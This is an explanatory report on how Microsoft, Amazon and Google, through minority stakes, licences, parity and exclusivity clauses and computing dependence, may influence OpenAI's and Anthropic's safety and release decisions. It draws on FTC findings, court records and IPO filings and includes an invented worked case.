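# Whether large technology companies can shape AI start-ups' safety and release decisions without owning them

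## The deals, and what would count as influence

Frontier AI start-ups build the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. As they grew, both relied on much larger technology companies, chiefly Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which have invested billions of dollars in them, rented them computers, sold their models to businesses and built those models into their own products. Google bought the AI laboratory DeepMind outright in 2014, but most of the later deals have not been acquisitions.

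When one company buys another, the buyer gets the final say. Under these newer deals, the start-up still decides how long to test a model, what the model should refuse to do and when to release it to the public. But the company that supplies the start-up's computers, and often much of its revenue, may have strong views on those decisions, and outsiders can seldom see how much influence those views have.

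In this report, "partner" means the larger company in such a deal and "start-up" means the smaller developer, even where "start-up" fits badly. For example, Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*, put Anthropic's value at $1.5 trillion on the day its shares began trading.

### Why start-ups need partners, and what partners get

AI start-ups look for a large partner mainly because they need computing power. Developers train a model by passing huge quantities of text and other data through thousands of specialised chips working in parallel, and the finished model needs chip time for every answer it gives. The big cloud companies, which rent out computers over the internet, own many of the data centres where this happens. A start-up that has written its software for one company's chips may have to rewrite it to use another's. Staff of the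 US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, read internal papers from three of these partnerships. Their report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), quotes one cloud company's judgement that the quality of results depended mostly on how much computing power a developer could use for training.

In April 2024 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the models then in training cost close to $1 billion each, and he expected the cost to reach $5 billion to $10 billion in 2025 and 2026. Selling shares to the public does not solve the funding problem. Anthropic's offering in November 2026 raised about $81 billion, by Lichtenberg's account, but the company had already promised Amazon at least $110 billion for computing over ten years.

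Cloud companies also bring start-ups customers. A bank that already runs its systems on Amazon's cloud can add Claude to its existing account. Amazon bills the bank, keeps a fee and passes on the rest. Sales through cloud companies made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. Start-ups try not to rely on a single sales channel. In a May funding announcement, Anthropic (2026) advertised Claude as the first frontier model available on all three of the largest clouds, though it named Amazon as its primary cloud provider and training partner.

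The partner benefits in several ways. Its shares may rise in value, and it takes a fee on sales. It rents computers to the start-up, so part of its investment comes back as revenue. It also gets models for its own products and learns from the start-up. FTC staff found that one cloud company had written internally that its start-up showed it, years ahead, what AI data centres would need. Another saw its partnership as a stopgap until its own models could compete.

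Anthropic's prospectus, which Lichtenberg quotes, describes Amazon, Google and Microsoft as investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors at the same time. These overlapping roles make it harder to guess what a partner wants. A partner that resells a start-up's models gains from an early release, but if it also sells its own models, it might not mind a late one. No large company wants to be associated with a release that goes badly wrong.

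### Three kinds of deal

Deals that stop short of a purchase take three main forms:

- A minority stake tied to cloud spending. The partner buys less than half of the shares, and the start-up promises to spend a set sum on the partner's computers. Amazon's investment in Anthropic works this way.
- A model licence. The larger firm gets permission to use the start-up's model in its own products, whether or not it owns any shares. In June 2024 Apple and OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would become part of Apple's software.
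- A licence-and-hire deal. The larger firm licenses the technology and hires the start-up's leaders or much of its staff, but leaves the company itself unbought. Microsoft made such a deal in March 2024 with Inflection, an AI start-up whose chief executive went on to run Microsoft's AI division.

Two companies can have more than one of these arrangements with each other. Amazon has a stake in Anthropic and also reportedly chose Claude for its Alexa voice assistant.

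The form of the deal affects where to look for influence. A stake combined with cloud spending creates a relationship that lasts for years, and the larger firm can use bills, capacity forecasts or regular meetings to apply pressure. A licence may cover only one product. The larger firm can refuse a model it dislikes for that product, but it may have little say over what the start-up does elsewhere. After a licence-and-hire deal, there may be hardly anyone left at the start-up to influence, because the people who made its safety and release decisions now report to the larger firm.

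### Ownership, control, influence and dependence

A partner acts "without ownership" when it has neither a majority of the start-up's shares nor legal control of the company, though it may still hold a large minority stake.

Ownership is a claim on a company's value, while control is the power to settle its decisions, usually through votes or the choice of directors. Owners usually have control, but at Anthropic the two are almost completely separate. Amazon held 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4% when trading began, all in shares without votes. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a structure in which a single share, held by a company that the co-founders set up, carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters but no claim on profits. A trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, elects most of the directors.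 The size of a stake is therefore a poor guide to influence at Anthropic, though Amazon and Google still matter despite having no votes.

Influence is weaker than control. It is the ability to affect a decision that somebody else makes. Competition law has its own tests for influence, which concern mergers and markets. A start-up depends on a partner when it needs something from that partner that it could not soon get elsewhere. Dependence can give the partner influence, but the partner may never use it. The dependence is also often mutual, since a partner that has built data centres around one start-up, or persuaded its own customers to adopt that start-up's models, would also lose from a quarrel.

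Amazon has no board seat at Anthropic, not even an observer's. However, it has agreed to provide up to $15 billion in financing, paid in $5 billion portions as Anthropic reaches computing-capacity milestones, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO*. This gives Amazon a kind of leverage, though the stated milestones don't concern how Anthropic tests its models.

### Safety decisions and release decisions

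A safety decision is a choice about testing, safeguards, permitted uses or the resources for safety work. Examples include paying outside experts to spend a month trying to get weapons advice out of a model, installing a filter that blocks such requests, and taking a tenth of the chips away from safety research to train the next model sooner.

A release decision covers whether, when, where and in what form a model becomes available. A start-up can choose its launch date and whether to open the model to everyone or only to vetted companies. It can sell access over the internet, which lets it watch for misuse and cut off a customer, or publish the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) for anyone to download and keep.

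A partner can care a great deal about release decisions and very little about safety decisions, because its sales plans include release dates but mostly not filter settings. The two are still hard to separate in practice, because setting a release date early limits how long a model can be tested before release. Anthropic warned investors that new models could arrive so quickly that it would lack the time to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

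A start-up's choice of sales channel can also affect who might misuse its model. Anthropic told investors that its checks on who its customers are vary by sales channel, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. The company also said it regularly makes judgement calls on whether a model is safe enough to release. Persuasion, even honest persuasion, could sway those decisions in a way it could not if release depended on a fixed pass mark.

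### Four questions

Someone who asserts that a partner shapes a start-up's decisions may be making as many as four claims at once:

1. Does the partner have a right or a source of pressure?
2. Did the partner use it?
3. Did a decision change as a result?
4. Did the change make the release safer or riskier?

Documents can often show whether a partner has the means to influence a start-up's decisions. A contract may give the partner a consent right, which lets it block a specified kind of decision, or only a consultation right, which entitles it to hear of a decision beforehand or to give its opinion. Securities filings show votes, spending commitments and the share of revenue that passes through a partner. The record is incomplete because companies keep many of the contracts confidential. Even so, it is much easier to find evidence that a partner could influence a decision than evidence that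 it did, which is probably why so many arguments stop at the first step.

Showing that a technology company actually influenced a start-up's decision requires evidence of what people did, such as an email, board minutes, sworn testimony or an account from someone who was in the room. When the FTC ordered five companies to hand over information in January 2024, it asked specifically about "decisions around new product releases". Its staff later noted that the extent to which partners had used their consultation rights varied. A lack of written records proves little, because partners may exert influence in phone calls that nobody documents.

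A start-up can also feel pressure when its partner has done nothing. Its managers may cut a test short because they expect the partner to be annoyed, even if no one there has said anything. Long-term bills can have a similar effect. Anthropic must pay for the computing it has promised to buy whether or not it uses it, while most of its revenue depends on how much customers use Claude, as the figures in Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) show. A late release can therefore cost the company money even if every partner is patient. In such cases the answer to the second question is no, but the third is still worth asking about the effect of the start-up's dependence rather than the partner's actions.

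Answering the third question requires knowing what the start-up would have done otherwise. The best evidence is a pair of dated plans, one from before the partner stepped in and one from after, with reasons recorded at the time. Without them, it is easy to mistake coincidence for influence, since start-ups also move dates because a rival has launched, the software has a fault or chips came late. Sometimes they also hear a partner out and then do what they had already planned.

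Answering the fourth question requires technical evidence about which tests the start-up ran, what the results were and which safeguards were working on release day. A large company's influence could make a release safer or less safe. Microsoft, for instance, promotes content filtering as part of the cloud service through which it sells OpenAI's models, and this may well make the models safer for Microsoft's customers. But Microsoft made that decision about its own service, so counting it as influence over OpenAI would require evidence that OpenAI changed something too.

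So even if a partner has leverage, the other questions remain open. It may not use that leverage, because it doesn't care about testing or fears driving the start-up to a competitor. It may push and fail, or it may successfully push for more caution. A hurried release doesn't prove that a partner applied pressure either, since start-ups can also rush on their own.

### An invented case: the two-month delay

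Suppose a start-up called Tern plans to release a model on 1 March. Its partner, Holloway, owns a fifth of Tern in non-voting shares and supplies most of its computers. Holloway has booked a hall for the same day to launch an office assistant that runs on the model. On 10 January Tern's testers discover that the model is much better than they expected at breaking into computer networks. They ask for two more months to test it and build safeguards, and on 15 January Tern's board agrees to wait until 1 May.

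Holloway has no right to set the release date, but it does have a source of pressure. Its contract entitles it to notice of any change of date. The contract also has a parity clause, which obliges Tern to offer its models on Holloway's cloud as early, and in as good a form, as on its own service. Neither term lets Holloway insist on a March release, because Tern can comply with the parity clause by delaying the release everywhere. The pressure comes from the extra chips that Tern is counting on in April, which Holloway has promised only informally.

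Whether Holloway uses this leverage is a separate question. Its head of products might simply launch the assistant with last year's model, in which case the inquiry would find that Holloway had leverage but didn't use it. Or a Holloway executive might call Tern's chief executive on 20 January and mention that another customer would be glad to have the April chips. If a follow-up email survives, the inquiry can conclude that Holloway used its leverage.

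On 25 January Tern's board moves the release from May back to 1 March. Holloway's call may have caused the change, but so may a rival's release of a comparable model on 22 January, which two of Tern's directors badly wanted to answer. If the board's minutes mention the April chips, that would be strong evidence that the call changed the decision. If they mention only the rival, the call remains one of two possible causes, and the answer to the third question is "unknown". If the board had kept the May date, Holloway would have used its power without changing the decision.

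Suppose the minutes do mention the chips. If Tern then drops the network tests and ships without the safeguards, the release is riskier than the one it had planned, even if no one ever misuses the model, because the comparison depends on what Tern knew and left unchecked on 1 March. But Holloway might want its launch enough to lend Tern forty security engineers and the chips to fit two months of work into five weeks. Holloway would then have moved the date, but the model may be as well tested as it would have been in May. Or the two companies might agree to release the model on 1 March only inside Holloway's assistant, with its network tools switched off, and to everyone else in May. How much risk that adds depends on whether users can find a way to switch the tools back on, which Tern would have to test before March.

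## Reading the contract: which rights reach safety and release decisions

Holloway's contract with Tern contained a right to notice and a parity clause. Both affected the release, but neither let Holloway choose the date. Contracts between real partners and start-ups have many more terms. The publicly known ones mostly concern money, chips and intellectual property, and few mention testing. An outsider therefore has to work out what each term would let the partner do if the start-up wanted to delay a model, rush its release or publish its weights.

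### What the FTC's orders brought out

FTC staff have given the fullest outside account of the terms. The commission issued its January 2024 orders under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it compel companies to answer questions and hand over documents even when it isn't building a case against them. The orders went to Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Google's parent, Alphabet, and covered Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and the separate partnerships that Amazon and Google have with Anthropic. The companies supplied material until September 2024.

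The commission required each company to produce its agreements, including any side letters, and documents showing how far it influenced its partner. It asked about decisions to launch, develop or discontinue a product, set its price, grant access to it, and hire or assign staff. It also asked for the dates and subjects of regular meetings. It did not ask specifically about safety testing. A company might have mentioned tests when answering a question about launches, but because the commission didn't ask about them directly, the report's scant mention of testing is only weak evidence that partners were not involved in it.

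The findings are also hard to attribute to particular companies. Staff had to combine or anonymise much of what they learned to protect trade secrets, so they often wrote that "at least one" partnership contained a term, and many details are redacted. Two rights described on the same page may come from different contracts. Staff did not assess whether anyone had broken the law, and they cautioned against assuming that other partnerships work like these three.

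All five commissioners voted to let staff publish the report, according to the FTC press release, but two dissented in part. Ferguson (*Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, 2025) argued that a study of three deals, finished within a year, could not support broad conclusions about the industry or even about the deals themselves. He told readers to skip the chapter on possible effects on competition, or to read it with "tremendous skepticism". Holyoak (*Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, 2025) shared his concerns and described the report as based on "snapshots". Their objections do not undermine the chapter on contract terms, and Ferguson praised what staff had drawn from the companies' papers.

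Holyoak also suggested studying whether agreements between such companies might include terms or design requirements that change consumer products in ways that restrict speech, though she gave no example of one. She was worried about political censorship, but such a clause would also limit what a model may talk about, and so would affect a safety decision more directly than anything staff reported.

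### Rights to block, to advise and to hear first

Investors commonly ask for consent rights over mergers, new share issues or the sale of important assets. These rights can indirectly affect safety when a safety plan requires one of those transactions. For instance, a start-up might want to raise money from a more patient investor so that it could afford a slower schedule, but need its partner's consent to issue the shares.

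The evidence on consultation rights is patchy. FTC staff found that in at least one partnership, the cloud company's executives could consult with or advise the start-up. One partnership gave the cloud company input on a subject redacted in the published report, so outsiders cannot tell whether it was the release schedule or something trivial. At least one gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions. Staff thought these rights might give cloud companies influence, but cautioned that partners had used them to varying extents and that some rights had less potential than others to affect a start-up's daily work.

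The value of advance notice depends mostly on when it arrives. If a start-up tells its partner about a delay after the board has voted, the partner can rearrange its own launch and perhaps complain. If the start-up has to tell its partner before the vote, the partner can also try to influence the decision by arguing, offering help or hinting at consequences. Early notice could also improve safety, because a cloud company that knows a model is coming can test it for weaknesses and report what it finds.

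A large company can also gain influence through a seat on a start-up's board, either as a director, who votes, or as an observer, who may attend but not vote. For more than three years, one person sat on the boards of Microsoft and OpenAI at the same time. Microsoft also held an observer's seat at OpenAI until 2024. When it gave up the seat, a company spokesperson said that Microsoft would keep receiving information from OpenAI, and described regular stakeholder meetings meant in part to strengthen collaboration on "safety and security". A partner can therefore lose a formal position and keep much of the access that came with it.

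### Parity clauses and launch order

A cloud company that resells a start-up's model doesn't want its customers to find that the start-up sells a newer or better version directly. FTC staff quoted one cloud company as saying it had sought parity in features, prices, marketing and pay for salespeople, and that its "core ask" was for models and their updates to be available at the same time.

At least one contract effectively required the start-up to keep the models on its partner's cloud on par with those on its own API, the connection through which other companies' software uses a model. According to staff, this meant the start-up could not release a new model on its own before launching it on the partner's cloud, or draw customers away with substantially better models of its own.

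Nothing else in the staff report comes as close to a release decision, and a little algebra shows what the term does and doesn't fix. Let P be the date on which the model reaches the partner's cloud and S the date on which it reaches the start-up's own service. The term requires that

P ≤ S.

Suppose the start-up planned both launches for 1 March and its testers ask for another 60 days. The new dates are P + 60 and S + 60, so the inequality still holds. It would also hold after a delay of any other length, or if the start-up brought both launches forward and tested for a week instead of a month, because the condition does not include the number of days of testing before P. The term fixes the order of the launches and one place where the model must appear, but the start-up can still choose the date and the amount of testing.

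Order can matter for safety, though, because start-ups sometimes want to release a model in stages. Suppose a start-up would like to run a new model for a month on its own service, where it can watch how people misuse the model, before anyone else sells it. The term rules that out if a limited trial counts as a release, but staff did not publish the definition of a release. If the trial does count, the start-up would have to include the partner's cloud in it, make it small enough to fall outside the definition, or skip it.

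Updates raise a similar problem. If a start-up learns that users have found a way around one of its safeguards, it will want to fix its own service immediately. A clause that covered updates as well as new models might, if the parties read it strictly, delay the fix until the partner could install it too. A careful lawyer would include an exception for urgent repairs, but the staff report does not show whether any of the contracts had one.

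Under a first-launch term, the start-up must wait if the partner isn't ready, and installing a large model on a cloud service takes work. The start-up might use the extra time for testing. But a partner that could delay without penalty would have something close to a veto over the launch, so it matters whether the contract sets the partner a deadline.

A first-launch term may also change nothing, because the start-up may already want to launch that way. According to FTC staff's summary, one company told the agency that a start-up intended to put deployment on cloud platforms ahead of deployment on its own services.

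### Exclusivity, licences and borrowed engineers

Exclusivity terms restrict where a start-up may sell or buy, whereas parity clauses leave it free to sell through several clouds. Multiple partnerships in the FTC study limited what a start-up could share with cloud companies other than its partner. Exclusivity limits release because a model that may appear on only one cloud will not reach customers who insist on another. It can also make a model easier to supervise, because the start-up has to trust fewer sellers to check their customers.

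Exclusive supply of computing affects more of the start-up's work. When Microsoft and OpenAI renewed their deal in 2023, they announced that Azure, Microsoft's cloud, would power all of OpenAI's computing for both research and products. Research includes safety research, so a team that wanted many chips for a month of tests would have been using Microsoft's machines. The exclusivity term did not entitle Microsoft to refuse such a request, but it meant OpenAI could not simply rent the chips from another company.

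A licence, by contrast, lets the partner make its own release decisions. Multiple partnerships gave the cloud company access to core technology such as models, training methods and source code, in some cases with the right to test or sell it. If a licence covers a model as soon as the start-up has trained it, the partner can put that model into search or office software even if the start-up keeps it out of its own products. Outsiders can seldom tell from the published summaries when the licence begins to apply to a new model, whether the partner must keep the start-up's safeguards in place, or whether the start-up can demand the model back if it finds a serious fault.

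A broad licence also means that a partner has less to lose in a dispute with the start-up. In November 2023 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that if OpenAI disappeared, "we have all of the rights to continue the innovation", and added that Microsoft had the people, computers and data too. If a start-up halts work on a model over safety concerns, its partner may be legally able to continue without it. The start-up's managers know this before they decide, which could weaken the case for stopping even if the partner never mentions it.

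Some partnerships put the two companies' engineers in the same team. At least one provided for employees to move to the other company, build products together and spend most of their time working with their partner's staff. One of the companies called these employees "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge. Another document recorded interest in having senior engineers and data scientists work with the partner on faster responses, new model designs, training and fine-tuning.

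In fine-tuning, developers adjust a trained model to behave more as they want, often by having people rank its answers. This stage shapes much of what the model will and won't do, so an engineer on loan might work close to a safety decision even if no contract mentions safety. A partner also has less need of formal rights to notice when its own employee is on the team that is running late. However, the tasks that staff listed were technical, and staff reported no case in which a visiting engineer had changed a safeguard. Information can also flow to the start-up, which gets help from the cloud company's specialists when its systems fail.

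### Microsoft and OpenAI from 2019 to 2023

The Microsoft-OpenAI partnership allows a closer look because several versions of its terms are public, at least in outline. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it about $38 million, sued it in 2024, alleging that it had abandoned its promises to remain a nonprofit and share its technology openly. FindLaw's *Musk v. Altman* reproduces an order in the case, dated 15 January 2026, in which Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers set out the first three agreements as part of a mostly undisputed factual record. Announcements from Microsoft (2025) and OpenAI (2026) cover the two most recent versions.

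| Agreement | Microsoft's money or stake | Terms that could bear on release |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $1 billion, with a claim on profits of up to $20 billion | Microsoft is the only cloud supplier. It gets an exclusive one-year licence to sell one model, which OpenAI may not open-source in that year. |
| March 2021 | $2 billion more, with a right to redeem up to $12 billion | Microsoft gets wider rights to sell what results from the work. |
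| January 2023 | $10 billion more, with a right to redeem up to $60 billion at first | Microsoft's intellectual property rights widen again. |
| October 2025 | About 27% of the company, worth roughly $135 billion | Microsoft's licence runs through 2032. OpenAI may publish the weights of some models. |
| April 2026 | Still a major shareholder | The licence is no longer exclusive. OpenAI may sell on any cloud, but its products ship first on Azure. |

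The 2019 ban on open-sourcing is the clearest case in this record of a partner's contract restricting how a model could be released. OpenAI's founders had agreed in 2015 that it would seek to open-source its technology for the public benefit, but the 2019 agreement with Microsoft barred it from open-sourcing the licensed model for a year. Microsoft's chief executive, Nadella, had himself worried about OpenAI's dependence on a partner when it launched in 2015 with Amazon's cloud business among its donors. He asked colleagues how it could stay truly "open" if it depended on Amazon's cloud alone, according to GeekWire, which drew on court filings.

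It is less clear that the ban changed what OpenAI did. In March 2018, more than a year before the deal, Sam Altman, one of OpenAI's founders and later its chief executive, told Microsoft about plans for a commercial venture selling hardware and services for training AI. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wondered in an email whether OpenAI's big donors knew. He couldn't imagine that they had funded an open effort so that it could build a "closed, for profit thing". OpenAI was evidently moving towards business by its own choice, and might have kept the model closed without the ban.

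It is also unclear whether the ban made anyone less safe. It let OpenAI keep the ability to cut off customers who misused the model, but it also prevented outside researchers from studying the model in ways that only published weights allow. Which effect was larger would depend on what the model could do, which the order doesn't describe.

Notes from an October 2020 meeting of Microsoft executives contain the phrase "we are effectively owning", which the judge presumed referred to OpenAI. The judge cited the notes as evidence of what Microsoft might have known about OpenAI's alleged duties to its donors. The phrase records an executive's impression and is not evidence that Microsoft had a right to decide anything.

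The order describes the 2021 and 2023 amendments chiefly as giving OpenAI more supercomputers in return for wider intellectual property rights for Microsoft. Its summary includes no terms on launch dates or tests. The two companies had a joint Deployment Safety Board from 2021 to review frontier models before release, but the order does not mention it.

### The power to block a merger

A different term in the 2019 deal caused a dispute inside OpenAI. The company's charter promised that if another developer came closer to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) safely, OpenAI would stop competing with that developer and use its resources to help. This promise was known as "merge and assist". AGI has no agreed definition, but people generally use the term for a system that can match humans at most intellectual work. The promise was meant to prevent a race in which companies cut back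 on safety for fear of coming second.

Dario Amodei, who led safety work at OpenAI before he left to start Anthropic, gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands during the negotiations with Microsoft. The top demand was to keep merge-and-assist, and Altman agreed to it. As the deal was closing in June 2019, Amodei found a provision that let Microsoft block any merger by OpenAI. He concluded that "eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed". According to Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz's 2026 account in The New Yorker, which Zvi quotes at length in *OpenAI #16*, Altman denied that the provision existed, Amodei read it aloud to him, and a colleague then confirmed it. Altman told the reporters that he did not remember this.

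Amodei now runs OpenAI's main rival, and much of the account rests on his notes and recollections. Altman's reply, however, is about the conversation and doesn't settle whether the provision existed. The January 2026 order doesn't list a veto over mergers among the 2019 terms, but the judge was summarising the agreement for a dispute about donations, so the omission is only weak evidence that there was no veto.

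If the reported wording is right, the veto covered only part of the promise. OpenAI could have stopped training new models, or lent its researchers to the safer rival, without merging with anyone. But it could no longer decide on its own to combine the two companies, with all their staff, models and computers. That would have been the most convincing way to keep the promise, because a company that only pauses can start again. Tech Brew, a technology newsletter, described the provision more broadly, as a veto over any merger resulting from the promise.

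So Microsoft reportedly had a right to veto mergers that also covered one of OpenAI's most important safety commitments, although the word "merger" has nothing to do with safety. There is no public sign that Microsoft used it. Farrow and Marantz pointed out that in June 2025 Altman wrote that "the takeoff has started", which was arguably the point when the charter called for OpenAI to work with others. OpenAI went on competing, but it had many reasons of its own to do so, and no one has reported that it proposed a merger and Microsoft refused. Neither of the two later announcements mentions the veto, so outsiders cannot tell whether it is still in force.

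### The clause that depended on AGI

For years Microsoft's rights also depended on how capable OpenAI's systems became. Its exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, and Azure's exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models through an API, would end if OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI). On paper this protected OpenAI's mission, because Microsoft, its largest investor, would not automatically get the rights to its most powerful system.

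The clause also made a great deal of money depend on a technical judgement. OpenAI stood to gain if it announced AGI early, and Microsoft if the announcement came later. Developers use much the same evidence, about what a model can do and how reliably, to decide whether it needs stronger safeguards. If a company's lawyers are waiting to see whether a test result might end a contract, its researchers may find it harder to describe that result frankly. There is no published example of this happening at OpenAI, but it is a foreseeable effect of the clause.

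In December 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported on documents that OpenAI had distributed to investors. According to Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, they showed that Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed to treat AGI as achieved only when OpenAI had systems capable of generating the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Because this threshold depends on profit, the clause was no use as a warning that a model was dangerous. A model could be able to help design a weapon and still fall short of the threshold, and an unremarkable but lucrative model might meet it.

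Under the October 2025 agreement, it would still be up to OpenAI to declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration, so OpenAI could no longer end Microsoft's rights by itself. In the published terms, the panel acts only after OpenAI has made a declaration, and its verdict determines how long certain commercial rights last. Those terms give the panel no role in deciding whether a model is safe enough to release, and they don't specify who picks the experts or what standard they apply.

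The same agreement made Microsoft's rights depend less on AGI. Its rights to models and products would run through 2032 and would include models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". That phrase is the only mention of safety in the list of new terms, and the announcement does not specify who decides what is appropriate. Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. Until then, this access would cover models that OpenAI meant only for research or internal use. Microsoft could therefore have rights connected with a model that OpenAI had decided not to release.

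The April 2026 agreement removed the link between AGI and the largest remaining payments. OpenAI now pays Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft's licence to models and products still runs through 2032. Under these terms, neither company gains or loses money when OpenAI describes a model as AGI, which should make an honest assessment a little easier. The April announcement doesn't mention the panel or the research methods, so it's unclear whether AGI could still end Microsoft's access to those methods.

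### What the last two agreements changed about release

According to the October 2025 list, which OpenAI also published, OpenAI "is now able to release open weight models that meet requisite capability criteria". The word "now" suggests that an earlier version of the contract restricted such releases in some way. The rest suggests that a restriction remains, because the permission covers only models that meet the criteria.

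Neither company explained those criteria in the announcement. If they set an upper limit on capability, they would prevent the public from downloading the most dangerous models. They would also keep the most valuable models on paid services, where Microsoft takes a share of the revenue. The limit's wording wouldn't show whether the negotiators wanted it for safety or for revenue. To show that Microsoft had influenced a release through this term, someone would need to find a model that OpenAI wanted to publish but withheld because of it.

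The October terms also loosened Microsoft's control over where models could appear. OpenAI could now sell API access to US national security customers on any cloud. It could also develop some products jointly with other companies, although any resulting API products had to stay on Azure. The terms restricted Microsoft as well. If it used OpenAI's intellectual property to build AGI before OpenAI had declared AGI, its models would be subject to thresholds on computing power. Those thresholds were far larger than the systems used to train the leading models of the day, so they would hardly have constrained Microsoft at the time, but they show that a start-up can also use a contract to restrict its partner.

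In April 2026 Microsoft lost most of its remaining exclusivity. OpenAI could now offer all its products on any cloud, and Microsoft's licence became non-exclusive. Microsoft also stopped sharing its own revenue with OpenAI. *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026) noted that OpenAI already had deals with Amazon's and Google's clouds, so the amendment was partly Microsoft's formal approval of a change already under way.

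Microsoft remained OpenAI's primary cloud partner, and OpenAI's products will still "ship first on Azure", with one exception. Like the parity clause that the FTC's staff described, this sets the order of launches but leaves the date to OpenAI. The announcement doesn't state how long Azure's head start must be, so an hour might be enough. It also doesn't define shipping on Azure. A ChatGPT launch might qualify if OpenAI runs ChatGPT on Azure's computers, or the model might also have to be on sale to Microsoft's own cloud customers.

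The exception is harder to interpret. Microsoft and OpenAI both published the same wording, which says products ship first on Azure "unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support the necessary capabilities". Foley paraphrased this as Microsoft being unable or unwilling, which is probably how most people would read it. On that reading, OpenAI could go straight to another cloud whenever Azure lacked something a new product needed.

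Taken literally, though, "cannot and chooses not to" requires both conditions. Suppose OpenAI finishes a product that needs a kind of chip Azure doesn't have, and Microsoft promises to install the chips by the autumn. Microsoft cannot support the product yet, but it has not declined to. OpenAI might then have to hold the launch until autumn, even if its testers were satisfied in June and Amazon had the chips ready. The full contract may well settle the point with a deadline or a better definition. If it doesn't, Microsoft could use the term to make OpenAI wait, but it could not force OpenAI to launch sooner under either reading.

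## Measuring dependence on a partner's computing power, money and customers

A start-up that is free to set its own launch date may still choose the date its partner prefers, for fear of losing computing power, investment or customers. No contract term describes this pressure, so outsiders have to estimate it from what the start-up would lose in a dispute with its partner and how long it would take to recover.

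### A threat that nobody has to make

Return to Tern, the invented start-up whose testers wanted two more months, and suppose that its contract with Holloway has no terms about releases at all. Holloway supplies most of Tern's computers and can stop doing so after giving notice. Before the board votes on the delay, Tern's finance director might work out what it would cost if Holloway took offence:

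E = p × m × (R − N).

Here E is the expected cost, p is the chance that Holloway withdraws its computers, and m is what Tern loses each month without them. R is the number of months Tern needs to find and set up replacements, and N is the number of months' notice it gets. If R is no greater than N, Tern can move in time and the cost is zero.

Suppose Tern would lose $40 million a month if its partner withdrew, and that it needs eight months to move but gets only three months' notice, leaving a gap of five months. If the finance director puts the chance of withdrawal at one in ten, the expected cost is 0.1 × $40 million × 5, or $20 million, on top of the sales Tern will miss by launching late. A more nervous director who puts the chance at one in two gets $100 million, which makes two months of extra testing harder to justify.

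This calculation uses Tern's guess at how likely Holloway is to link chips to launch dates, even if Holloway is in fact content to wait until May. A stray remark over dinner could raise that guess, and a written promise never to make the link could bring it close to zero.

Switching costs, meaning the money and time it takes to move to another supplier, make R larger. Sales through the partner make m larger. Investment that the partner has promised but not yet paid gives the start-up more to lose. Real partners also have milder options than withdrawal, such as delivering the next batch of chips late or letting their salespeople push a different model. These may need no notice and leave little evidence, so a start-up might reasonably worry about them more than about a formal termination.

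### Customers who pay through the cloud

Anthropic's share offering provides figures for much of this dependence. Reuters saw a confidential draft of the prospectus in September 2026. Anthropic filed the public version on 26 October and amended it on 2, 10 and 17 November. Some of the most important figures changed between drafts, so a figure is of little use without its date.

Sales through partners' clouds grew from 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 to 32% in 2024 and 47% in 2025, Reuters reported from the September draft. Those figures cover Amazon and Google. The share was 48% in the first half of 2026, but that figure also includes Microsoft, so dependence on Amazon and Google may have levelled off or fallen slightly. In dollars, cloud sales still rose, from about $2.16 billion in all of 2025 to about $7.8 billion in the first half of 2026 (48% of Anthropic's $16.3 billion in revenue).

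The partners charge for this. In 2025 Anthropic paid them roughly $351 million in distribution fees, by Reuters' analysis, and

$351 million ÷ $2,160 million ≈ 0.16,

so they kept about 16 cents of every dollar their customers spent on Claude. Anthropic counts the full dollar as revenue and the 16 cents as a marketing cost. OpenAI has told investors that this method inflates its rival's revenue, while Anthropic maintains that it follows established accounting practice. If one deducts the fees from both the cloud sales and the total, the clouds' share of 2025 revenue drops from 47% to about 43%, which is hardly a different picture.

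The fee may have risen steeply since then. According to Hindustan Times, which carried Bloomberg's account of the October filing, Anthropic's fees to channel partners were $2.7 billion higher in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier. Dividing that increase by $7.8 billion gives about 35 cents per dollar. But "channel partners" includes companies besides the three cloud providers, so 35 cents probably overstates what the cloud providers kept.

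It would be wrong to conclude that Anthropic would have lost 47% of its 2025 revenue if Amazon and Google had stopped selling Claude. Some customers would have bought it directly, and Anthropic would then have kept the fee. Let r be the share of the cloud business that would have followed. Leaving aside the cost of running the models, Anthropic's loss in billions of dollars is

2.16 × (1 − 0.16 − r).

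If half the business had followed, the loss would have been about $0.7 billion, or 16% of that year's revenue. If more than 84% had followed, Anthropic would have come out ahead. Nobody outside the companies knows r, the share that would have followed. Anthropic sets the prices and it contracts directly with these customers, which should make them easier to keep. But many large businesses buy through a cloud account because they don't want another supplier to approve and pay.

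Cloud companies also collect payments from Anthropic's customers. At the end of 2025 they were responsible for collecting 60% of the $909 million that customers owed Anthropic, or about $545 million, and Anthropic warned investors that disputes or delays could hurt its cash flow. A smaller start-up might struggle to pay its staff if a partner withheld half a billion dollars for a quarter, but Anthropic has enough cash that this would not be a serious threat.

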